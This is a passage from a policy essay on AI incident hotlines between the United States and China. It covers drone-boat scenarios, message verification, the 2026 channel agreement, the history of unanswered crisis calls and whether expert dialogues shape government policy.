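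Collisions also matter less to both sides when nobody is on board. In March 2023, a Russian fighter harassed an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and then collided with it, and the drone crashed in international waters. Shugart doubts that any confidence-building measure would have prevented this. The 1972 rules worked partly because every captain wanted to bring the crew home, and that motive is absent when two drones meet.

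The yearly review could carry over, with some changes. Naval officers could bring recordings of each encounter and compare what the two machines did. Finding out why the machines acted as they did would be harder without each other's code and sensor records. A navy that found a fault could correct every boat at once, which it couldn't do by reprimanding one captain. The other navy would have to wait for the next close encounter to see whether the correction had worked.

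## Warning channels for AI incidents

When a drone boat strays towards a rival's ships, its owner may be the only one who knows that nobody ordered it there. An incident channel lets the owner tell the rival before the rival reacts. The United States and China agreed to set one up in September 2026, but they already had several emergency lines, which China has often left unanswered.

### From detection to the first message

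An AI system's owner may not be the first to notice an incident. In the earlier example of a false cyber alarm, country B's radar picture froze and nobody in country A knew. A channel therefore has to carry questions as well as warnings. But questions can reveal secrets. If B asked about the radar, A would learn that B was partly blind. B could instead ask why traffic from A was flooding a particular server, without mentioning what depended on it.

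The owner then has to decide whether to send a warning. In the example, A's engineers could have found their error within the hour, but B jammed a satellite link eight minutes after the flood began, so a warning that waited for an explanation would have come too late. Duty officers therefore need a threshold they can apply before they know the cause, and permission to act on it without a minister's approval. The threshold can also be too low, because every warning exposes a fault, and officers who receive warnings every day will stop reading them closely.

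In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a distinct event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This definition covers a runaway cyberattack on power grids, but a stray drone boat that has hurt nobody would probably fall below the threshold, even if it was about to start a battle. For military systems, a better threshold would be whether the other side could mistake the event for an attack.

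Tianjiao Jiang, the Fudan University scholar whose red lines for nuclear command appear above, has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. According to AsiaOne, a government could use it to explain that an act was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last option matters most in the first minutes, when the government will rarely know the cause. If it blamed a software fault and later found that a hacker was responsible, its correction would look like a lie.

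The following message is an invented illustration, from country A to country B.

> This is message 1, sent at 03:22 UTC. At 03:10 UTC, one of our uncrewed patrol boats left its assigned area. It is 12 nautical miles west of your ships and is heading towards them at 20 knots. It is armed. We have found no order for this movement. We do not yet know the cause, which could be a fault, outside interference or a mistake by our own staff. We are trying to stop the boat. We have ordered our other uncrewed boats in the area back to port. If it comes within two nautical miles of your ships, you may disable it. We will not treat that as an attack. Please confirm that you have received this message. We will write again by 03:40 UTC, even if we know nothing more.

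The sender gives facts B can check but leaves out how the boat navigates and why the stop command has failed. The message also avoids the phrase "loss of control", which the American and Chinese glossaries define differently. At 20 knots, the boat would come within two miles of B's ships in half an hour, so B has time to read the message and the promised update before it has to act.

### Why the receiver might believe it

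A government that had planned an attack could send a similar message as a cover story. The message should reassure B only to the extent that a lying government would find it harder to send than an honest one would.

Suppose that B at first sees a 20 percent chance that the boat strayed by accident. B expects an honest government to issue a bare denial after 90 percent of accidents, and an attacker to issue one 60 percent of the time. After receiving a denial, B should put the chance of an accident at

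(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

The denial hardly helps. But now suppose that A also gives the boat's position, withdraws its other boats and lets B disable the stray one. If an honest government would do all this after 70 percent of accidents, and an attacker only 5 percent of the time, the chance becomes

(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 78%

These numbers are invented, but they show why the parts of the message that put the sender at a disadvantage matter. Giving B permission to disable the boat would spoil an attack, but it is also a risk for an honest sender, because B might recover the wreck and study it. An admiral may therefore want to delete that permission, even though it would do the most to convince B.

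A could also send a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the boat's records that does not reveal their contents. If A later showed the records to investigators, the investigators could repeat the calculation and confirm that nobody had changed them since the message. This check would not expose a government that had prepared false records before sending the hash.

B's first reply only needs to confirm receipt. B can then ask questions, report what its own sensors show or announce that its ships are turning away. Once the danger has passed, the two sides can compare their records, as American and Soviet naval officers did each year, and A can explain what it has corrected.

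### What the two governments agreed in September 2026

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, days before President Xi Jinping's state visit, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The negotiators did not discuss export controls on chips. Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, reports that Bessent and his counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, discussed AI agents that escape control and non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks.

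Both governments announced the channel after the summit, in almost the same words. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) describes it as "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted by ChinaTechNews in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses the phrase "AI incidents". Both governments also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting planned "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one.

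Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The term is harmless if it is only a new name for AI, but if American officials take it to mean the most advanced models, the software that steers a patrol boat might not count as "super intelligence".

Neither text mentions military systems, and most of the evidence suggests the negotiators had civilian ones in mind. A treasury secretary and a vice premier responsible for the economy led the talks. China's commerce ministry placed the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's list also includes a separate promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on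 crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". An incident involving a stray drone boat might fall under that memorandum, but an attack by a military AI system on a civilian network could fall under either arrangement. Officials could lose time in the first minutes working out which one to use.

The channel was still a plan on 3 October, when Brown reported that Bessent "plans to propose" a notification process and thought that Beijing would agree. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent again described the channel as something the two countries were setting up, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either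 government should do after an alert. Bessent expected the November talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced models and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary listed neither.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

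### Who should run it

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, another IAPS proposal, would make the channel part of a permanent body. The body would have four functions:

1. Develop shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents.
2. Exchange information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's own rules.
3. Set procedures for notifying the other side of an incident.
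4. Consult after an incident and review what happened.

A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, covering both military and civilian matters. Godek and Elmgren base this format on the two countries' maritime consultations. They argue that such talks can last if they happen regularly, keep to a narrow subject and give each side something it wants.

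Existing defence channels would handle military AI "in the physical world", such as drones. These channels are the defence telephone link (a hotline between the two militaries), the maritime consultations and the annual talks between defence policy officials. Using them would be faster than negotiating new military channels, but their existing procedures would carry over. The defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, according to Elmgren and Koh. The drone boat in the sample message would have reached B's ships 47 hours before a call could take place.

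Elmgren and Koh prefer that civilian agencies host the channel, because governments tend to cut military contacts first when relations worsen. On the American side, they suggest the State Department, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. On the Chinese side, they suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator. The channel would be voluntary and cover technical facts about shared dangers, such as malfunctions and stolen models. Governments would use other channels to deal with clearly hostile acts by the other state.

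A warning channel with a civilian host is better suited to an incident at an AI company than to one at sea, where only the navy knows what its boat was supposed to do. One remedy would be to copy the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms-control notifications with other countries. Its director is a State Department official and its deputy is a serving military officer. Elmgren and Koh mention this model, but would take the deputy for an AI version from CAISI. For military incidents, an officer who can contact the fleet directly would be more useful.

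The channel will be hard to staff wherever it is housed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* observes that in both countries the people who know most about testing AI models often lack authority, while those with authority lack the expertise. Elmgren and Koh add that neither country has a well-developed domestic system for reporting AI incidents, so a government may be slow to learn of an incident it should report.

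The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, emphasises regular contact. In *Before the first AI crisis*, published as the September summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". The institute also runs CATALINK, a project to build a global communications system that would keep working in a crisis. Elmgren and Koh likewise want the two sides to use their channel for routine exchanges, so that the people using it know each other before the first real warning.

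### The record of unanswered calls

The United States and China set up a telephone link between their presidents in 1998 and a defence telephone link in 2008. They added video to the defence link in 2015 and opened a hotline on cybercrime in 2016. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) traces how China has responded to American calls and messages in tense moments, whether or not they came over these lines.

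| Year | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | President Jiang Zemin refuses President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | A Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collide | China's foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese vessel seizes an American underwater drone | The crew acknowledges American radio messages, then ignores them |
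| 2020 | China fears an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley reaches his Chinese counterpart and reassures him |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | The US defence secretary and Milley cannot reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | American forces shoot down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refuses the US defence secretary's call |

The closest precedent for a stray military drone is the large Chinese balloon that entered American airspace in late January 2023 and drifted across the country. After the Pentagon made this public, China said it was a civilian weather balloon blown off course, while the United States said it was spying. American forces shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, over the defence telephone link. China refused the call, saying the United States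 had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

American officials later told reporters that the balloon might have drifted off its planned route. It could have been a spy balloon that went off course by accident, so China's explanation could have been partly true and still misleading. China also gave the explanation only after the Americans had announced the discovery, when it was easy to dismiss as an excuse. An earlier message over the defence link might have been more convincing, but China would have had to admit that it was operating the balloon.

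Freeman and McFarland partly blame the Chinese chain of command. Information in the Chinese system mostly flows downwards, and officials below the top have little authority to make decisions in a crisis. A junior officer who spoke directly to a foreign government could also be accused of being under foreign influence. So nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the leadership has consulted the relevant parts of the party and state and settled on a response, which can take days. If this is right, a faster telephone link would achieve little, because the delay comes from settling on a response.

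But the same chain of command existed in 2020, when Milley got through. Perhaps China answered then because it feared an imminent attack and wanted to hear American intentions, whereas an American call in 2023 offered it little. Freeman and McFarland also describe a Chinese suspicion that crisis lines, like rules for encounters at sea, are "seatbelts for speeders" that encourage risky American operations near China. Chinese strategists have also written about crises as chances to show resolve and gain bargaining power, and leaving a call unanswered could serve that purpose by keeping the rival worried.

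An AI channel might therefore work better in some incidents than in others. If an American drone swarm headed for the Chinese coast, Beijing would badly want to know whether anyone had ordered it. But to warn Washington about a Chinese swarm, officials would have to admit an embarrassing failure before they knew who was to blame. Elmgren and Koh are hopeful because both governments have begun to worry about losing control of AI, and China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. That is a reason to expect cooperation over a runaway civilian model, but it is weaker evidence of what China would do if one of its own weapons malfunctioned near Taiwan.

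### How the Moscow–Washington line differed

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent urgent messages home by commercial telegraph. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled hoping that the telegraph messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, tells this story to explain why Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963. The line carried written messages over teleprinters, not calls on the red telephone of popular imagination, and writing gave each side time to translate and think. Operators tested the line around the clock.

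In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. The United States sent aircraft towards it, and Soviet commanders in the Mediterranean could have thought that the Americans were joining the war. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Like his message, an AI warning would have to explain what had apparently happened, what the sender's forces were doing and why.

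Freeman and McFarland write that the two governments used the line dozens of times. They offer several reasons why China has behaved differently. The Soviet Union and the United States were roughly equal in military power, and each feared a surprise nuclear attack by the other. The Chinese scholar Hu Bo argues that a weaker China cannot be as open. Wu Riqiang, also a Chinese scholar, argues that Beijing prioritizes building up and concealing its ability to retaliate over reassurance. The first reason may weaken as China's arsenal grows.

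The Soviet comparison offers only limited evidence that hotlines work. Ruhl points out that most crisis messages are classified and that nobody can know what would have happened without the line. The Soviet system was also strictly hierarchical, so hierarchy alone cannot explain China's silence.

A written format might still help with the chain of command. Freeman and McFarland take up Ruhl's suggestion of a text line that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying. A junior Chinese officer could confirm receipt without speaking for the government. The sender would at least know that the warning had arrived, but not whether anyone with authority had read it.

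### Forged voices and messages

AI can now clone voices cheaply, which makes the telephone a poor choice for a first warning. In 2025, the State Department told American diplomats that an impostor had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing style in messages to three foreign ministers. A forger who could reach a crisis line might invent an accident to explain away an attack, or send a threat in an admiral's voice. A government could also dismiss a genuine but unwelcome call as a fake.

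Colin Kahl's proposed pledge against faking official communications would not bind criminals or other states, so the two governments would also need a reliable way to verify messages. The Moscow line offers a precedent, because each government made the coding tapes for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy in the other capital. Because the tapes were delivered physically, an outsider could not simply join the line and send messages.

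A modern version could use digital signatures. Each government would keep a secret key and give the other a matching public key in person. A computer would combine the secret key with the text of a warning to produce a signature, and the receiver would check it with the public key. If someone changed "one boat" to "ten boats" on the way, the check would fail. Including the time and a message number in the signed text would let the receiver detect a genuine warning that a forger had recorded and sent again.

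To verify a voice or video call, the receiver could hang up and ring back on a number both sides had agreed in advance. The caller could also read out a one-time code from a sealed list the embassies had exchanged. Asking officers to judge whether a voice sounds right would be much less safe, especially when they are under stress and listening through an interpreter.

These methods show where a message came from, not whether it is true. A government can sign a false message, and anyone who steals its key can sign messages in its name. The two sides therefore need a way to cancel stolen keys and a second route, such as their embassies, for checking suspicious messages. Extra checks take time. An officer with eight minutes to decide might reasonably hold fire because of an unverified warning, but should not treat it as grounds to open fire.

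### What experts can prepare

Unofficial experts cannot staff the channel, but they can do much of the drafting. They could agree on a one-page form in English and Chinese, with boxes for the time, place, type of system, known harm, steps taken and next update. Elmgren and Koh suggest borrowing from the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and a classification of harms from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. These mostly describe civilian harms. A military form would also need a box for actions the receiver might misread, such as sending aircraft to recover a drone.

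Shared categories would help officials decide which incidents to report. An article published by Tsinghua CISS recommends the three used in the International AI Safety Report, which are misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. A stray drone boat would count as a malfunction, but the categories do not specify how serious a malfunction must be before an officer should report it. Experts could work through 20 or 30 invented cases and mark which ones each team would report. The governments would still have to negotiate over the cases on which the teams disagreed.

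Ruhl suggests modeling the agreement itself on a 1971 accord in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of certain nuclear incidents, including "unexplained" ones, and to give notice of some missile launches. An AI version could require countries to report unexplained acts by autonomous systems and give advance notice of new deployments. Notice of deployments would be harder to obtain because of the secrecy concerns described above.

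Drills would test whether the warning channels work under pressure. Retired officers from both countries could staff two mock duty desks and measure how long it takes to write, translate, approve and acknowledge a warning. The organiser could then add a forged voice, an unreachable senior official or a sender who is lying. If the Chinese team always waited for a leader's approval, the players could work out which replies a leader might authorise in advance. An acknowledgement of receipt would be the easiest to authorise, followed by a request for the drone's position and a promise to keep crewed ships away from it.

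## How expert proposals reach governments, and whether they change policy

Experts can draft a form for AI incident warnings and practise filling it in, but only a government can order its duty officers to send a warning. The case for expert dialogue therefore depends on the experts' ideas reaching the people who decide. There is good evidence that officials hear these ideas, but much less evidence that they act differently as a result.

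### Routes into government

Expert proposals usually reach governments through private briefings, like the one that the Americans who went to Thailand planned to give the Pentagon. Because the briefings are private, they can include remarks that nobody would publish, but outsiders can't find out whether officials acted on what they heard. Officials also hear only one team's version, from people who would like the trip to look worthwhile.

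Some experts take their ideas into office. In late 1960, Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow attended a Moscow conference held by Pugwash, an international movement of scientists concerned about nuclear weapons. Within weeks both were working for President Kennedy, Wiesner as science adviser. More recently, Michael Horowitz, who had proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems in 2021, joined the Pentagon and ran the office that revised its directive on autonomous weapons. The agreement he had proposed did not follow, even though he held a senior post. Others move from government into expert dialogues. Colin Kahl and Fu Ying both held high office before they joined the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, and may have brought their governments' ideas with them.

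Published texts reach the most people, and outsiders can check their dates and wording. Brookings published its paired American and Chinese papers on human control in September 2026, the month of the Washington summit. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered a discussion at Brookings in October. Coverage in a Chinese state newspaper suggests that Beijing did not mind readers hearing about the ideas, but it is weak evidence of whether any ministry had adopted them.

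Officials can also attend as observers, as CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue have suggested for their China–Europe series. Observers hear where the other team hesitates or its members disagree with each other, which written summaries usually leave out.

Private citizens occasionally speak to a minister directly. On 23 October 2026, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, met John Thornton, who co-chairs the Asia Society's board of trustees, and Thomas Friedman, a columnist for The New York Times. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in Russian, in *Глава МИД КНР призвал к совместным усилиям Китая и США* (2026), that Wang told them China and the United States could and must manage AI together, and should discuss rules and standards that the whole world could use. The two Americans said they hoped for closer cooperation on AI. Most of the information in that meeting seems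 to have passed from the minister to two people with large audiences in the United States. The same can happen in a formal dialogue, and a participant who mainly delivers a government's message is not changing that government's policy.

### One idea: human control over nuclear use

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had agreed on the same principle by spring 2024. Of everything the dialogue has produced, this principle comes closest to an official commitment. The experts' role in the presidents' statement is less clear from a longer timeline than from these two dates alone.

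| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2021 | The National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body set up by Congress, recommends that the United States affirm that only humans can authorise nuclear use, and seek the same promise from China and Russia |
| October 2022 | The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" |
| By spring 2024 | The Brookings–Tsinghua experts agree that humans must control the final decision |
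| May 2024 | A State Department official publicly asks China and Russia to match the promise that the United States, Britain and France have made |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm the principle in Lima |

The United States had committed to the principle about 18 months before that spring. Kahl was the Pentagon's top policy official when the Nuclear Posture Review came out, and he later helped lead the American team. So on the American side, the idea may well have passed from the government to the dialogue.

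If the experts changed anyone's mind, they probably did so in Beijing. Chinese participants could plausibly have told their ministries that the Americans were not laying a trap, or that the promise would not oblige China to reveal anything about its forces. But China also had its own reasons to agree. The Communist Party wants sole control of nuclear weapons, so it gave up very little by promising to keep machines out of the decision to use them.

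Better evidence would be a memo from a Chinese participant, dated before the decision, whose arguments appear in the official papers. An account by a Chinese negotiator with no stake in the dialogue would also help, as would signs that China had rejected the principle until its experts took it up. No such evidence is public. Chinese archives on the subject will probably stay closed for decades, so the lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think the experts had no influence.

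A calculation shows how little the Lima statement can prove by itself. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that the dialogue influences Chinese policy and that it doesn't. If the statement had a 75 percent chance of happening with that influence and a 60 percent chance without it, the observer should now put the chance that the dialogue has influence at

(0.5 × 0.75) ÷ (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 56%

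The figures are invented, but the increase will be small whenever the governments had good reasons to agree anyway.

The wording of the Lima statement also limits how much credit the experts can take. The 2022 American commitment covered "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decision. The Lima statement covers only the decision, so it leaves out the warning software that worries Jack Shanahan and others. The experts' principle was also about the final decision. Perhaps they had found the most that both governments would accept, which is useful for a dialogue to do, but they did not get either government to extend the promise to the information leaders receive.

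The AI incident channel may be a better example of influence. Christian Ruhl proposed an incidents hotline in 2024, two years before the governments agreed on one, and other experts had worked out many of the details. But officials could have thought of a hotline without experts, since Washington and Moscow had opened one in 1963. Experts' influence would be clearer if the final procedures included something unusual from their drafts, such as a duty to report incidents whose cause is still unknown.

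### The official talks, 2023 to 2026

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The talks took place in Geneva on a single day, 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials who worked on technology led the American delegation, while the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI and raised concerns about China's misuse of it. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry, which the Americans had said beforehand were not open to negotiation. The two sides issued no joint statement.

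The two governments discussed a second round that August but had not held one by the time Biden left office in January 2025. Neither has fully explained why. The delegations were badly matched, since China had sent diplomats who handle relations with Washington, while the United States had sent officials who handle technology. China also had little reason to continue a conversation that excluded its main complaint, and the United States was by then in the middle of an election. The leaders agreed on the Lima statement's sentence about nuclear weapons while their officials' talks on AI were paused.

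The Trump administration restarted the process at leader level when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the two leaders had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) said that the summit had brought few major new deals and left the strategic competition unchanged. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) was more hopeful, arguing that the meeting had helped make the handling of AI more pragmatic. One contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists hosted by Stanford University, counted the start of institution-building among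 the summit's less noticed but more profound achievements.

Officials held the first session in New York on 20 September, during trade negotiations. This arrangement avoided one problem of the Geneva meeting, because both delegations now came from economic ministries and answered to people close to their leaders. But it also left the discussion of military AI to officials who don't command any forces.

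Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to China's account, as reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue the AI dialogue and work together to prevent the misuse of AI. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs. On 26 September, the two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel, and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, but quoted analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

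Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had reached an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

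The two governments' accounts of these meetings have seldom matched as closely as they did in Lima.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Americans raised AI safety and China's misuse of AI | Chinese objected to American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| New York, September 2026 | Successful talks on trade and AI | First AI dialogue within the trade consultations |
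| Washington, September 2026 | A "super intelligence" dialogue, to meet by November | An AI dialogue, with the next round in November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in any military decision that uses AI | Closer coordination against AI security risks, and AI kept under human control |

The difference over Shenzhen matters most. Since 2023, Xi has called for AI to remain under human control, a phrase China included that year in its Global AI Governance Initiative. The principle covers both civilian and military AI. Xi may have privately accepted a specific military commitment, or he may have repeated the general principle, which Bessent then described in military terms. No Chinese official appears to have publicly confirmed Bessent's version.

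Trump gave another account at the White House on 20 November, saying that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. This is hard to reconcile with Trump's warning about regulation the day before, unless the rules are meant for governments and not companies.

### Did the November dialogue take place?

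As of early December, there appears to be no public report of a separate round of AI talks in November. The clearest evidence of what was planned is Bessent's speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the Shenzhen summit to advance the dialogue.

Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) quotes a remark that the Americans had begun working on a new round of AI talks, although its headline says the two countries had launched one. A week later, EconoTimes still described the talks as due.

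Officials may have met privately before or during the summit and counted that as the November round, or they may have missed the date. The month's known results are the leaders' meeting and Bessent's account of it. Neither government appears to have published the missing details of the incident channel. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, so the delay could still be short.

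### What the Shenzhen understanding would require

Bessent described the understanding in two ways that differ in scope. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and then that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Four cases, most discussed earlier, show how much the choice between these wordings matters.

| Case | If it covers any military decision | If it covers only major operations |
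|---|---|---|
| A Patriot battery in automatic mode fires at an aircraft | Forbidden, unless switching on automatic mode counts as involvement | Probably allowed |
| Defensive software floods a foreign server without asking anyone | Forbidden | Unclear, because nobody has defined a major cyber operation |
| Officers approve 340 targets a day, some of them recommended by AI | Allowed | Allowed |
| A program launches a nuclear weapon | Forbidden | Forbidden |

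The broad version would rule out automatic defences that both navies rely on, so neither military is likely to have accepted it. The narrow version would allow most of the accidents that worry the experts, because those accidents start small.

Neither version would affect the officers approving hundreds of targets, because "involved" does not require a person to have enough time or information to refuse. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The experts could help here, for example by carrying out Sun Chenghao's proposal to break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps.

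If the governments adopted such a breakdown, its origin would be fairly easy to trace, because it would contain details that officials had not published. The general idea that humans should stay in charge is too common to trace to a source.

### Scientists and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The strongest historical evidence that expert talks can change policy comes from missile defence. In January 1964, at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that the United States and the Soviet Union should both avoid building large missile defences. If one country built interceptors, the other would add enough warheads to get through them.

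Suppose an interceptor costs as much as a warhead and has a 50% chance of stopping one. A hundred interceptors would stop about 50 warheads, and the rival could offset this by building 50 more. The defender would have spent twice as much as the attacker and be no safer. In a crisis, each country might also fear that the other would strike first and rely on its defences to stop the weakened retaliation.

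Many Soviet participants found this argument strange because they thought a government had a duty to protect its cities. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Johnson much the same in June 1967. But Soviet leaders agreed to negotiate the following year, and in May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites with 100 interceptors per site.

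Emanuel Adler, in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), traces the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and about how to test them. American strategists and scientists worked out the theory of arms control in the late 1950s, brought it into Kennedy's administration and then spread it to Soviet colleagues. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), covers the Soviet side. Scientists such as Mikhail Millionshchikov, a senior figure in the Soviet Academy of Sciences, heard the American arguments at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet-American study group, and could take them to the Soviet leadership.

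This is better evidence than the Lima statement because the Soviet government first took the opposite view publicly, then moved to a position that resembled an argument its scientists had heard from Americans. Historians can also check the connection using memoirs, interviews and some Soviet documents.

The experts were still only part of the cause. The Soviet defences around Moscow were expensive and would not have stopped a large attack. In 1969, the US Senate narrowly approved an American system, which gave Soviet leaders a new reason to want limits on both countries' defences. Without these pressures, the scientists' argument might not have changed policy. But the pressures were not enough on their own, because someone still had to persuade Soviet leaders that a limit on defence could make them safer.

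Evangelista also explains why the same idea can do better in one country than in another. In the Soviet system, experts had few ways to reach the top, but a leader who accepted an idea could impose it. Experts in the United States had many ways to reach policymakers, but so did their opponents. By 1967, experts had largely convinced Defense Secretary Robert McNamara of the case against large missile defences, but not everyone whose support the president needed. In a speech that September, McNamara made that case and then announced that the United States would build a small system.

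If China works like the Soviet Union in this respect, expert dialogue might seem to achieve nothing for years and then suddenly affect policy. That is encouraging for its supporters but makes their claim hard to test, because a dialogue that is about to succeed looks the same as one that never will. The treaty came eight years after the Udaipur conference, which gives some idea of how long it is reasonable to wait. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had been running for seven years in October 2026.

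The comparison is limited because satellites could check that neither government was building a large missile defence once both had accepted the argument against doing so. Much of the restraint in military AI would be invisible, and experts have to persuade both governments that it is still worthwhile.

In 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismic instruments near the Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk. American officials had long doubted that the Soviet Union would allow monitoring on its territory. The experiment proved to both governments that such monitoring was possible, though it did not bring a test ban. An equivalent for AI might be a joint trial of a method for showing that a civilian drone's software had not changed since it was tested.

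### The US–China nuclear dialogue

The least encouraging precedent is a dialogue on nuclear strategy that American and Chinese experts held about once a year from 2004. Serving officials and officers took part in a private capacity. The Americans hoped the talks would lead to regular official ones, but the dialogue ended around 2019 without doing so, as Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official who took part, described in *Taking Stock* (2020).

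The dialogue helped the participants understand how the other side thought about deterrence. But if a government can learn what it wants to know from unofficial talks, it has less need to accept official ones, where it would have to answer questions on the record. China was especially tempted to settle for unofficial talks because it had a much smaller arsenal and relied on secrecy to protect it.

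China and the United States held official arms control talks in Washington in November 2023, four years after the dialogue ended. Scholars and former officials resumed unofficial nuclear talks in Shanghai in March 2024. That July, China suspended the official talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Fifteen years of semi-official meetings had not produced a lasting official channel, but after the suspension, the unofficial talks were among the few places left to discuss nuclear weapons.

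Dialogue on AI has already gone further than dialogue on nuclear weapons did in the 2000s, since the American and Chinese governments opened official talks within seven years of the first Brookings–Tsinghua meeting. It isn't clear that the experts deserve the credit. In the public record of 2026, the process starts with the two leaders and continues through a trade negotiation run by officials whom the military experts don't usually brief. Rapid progress in AI also gave both governments a new reason to talk, whereas nuclear weapons were already a familiar danger in the 2000s. The experts may have influenced what the talks covered more than the decision to hold them.

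### Stalling, false reassurance and rewards

Sceptics conclude from this record that China uses talks to gain time and wins concessions just for attending, and that the resulting statements create a false sense of safety.

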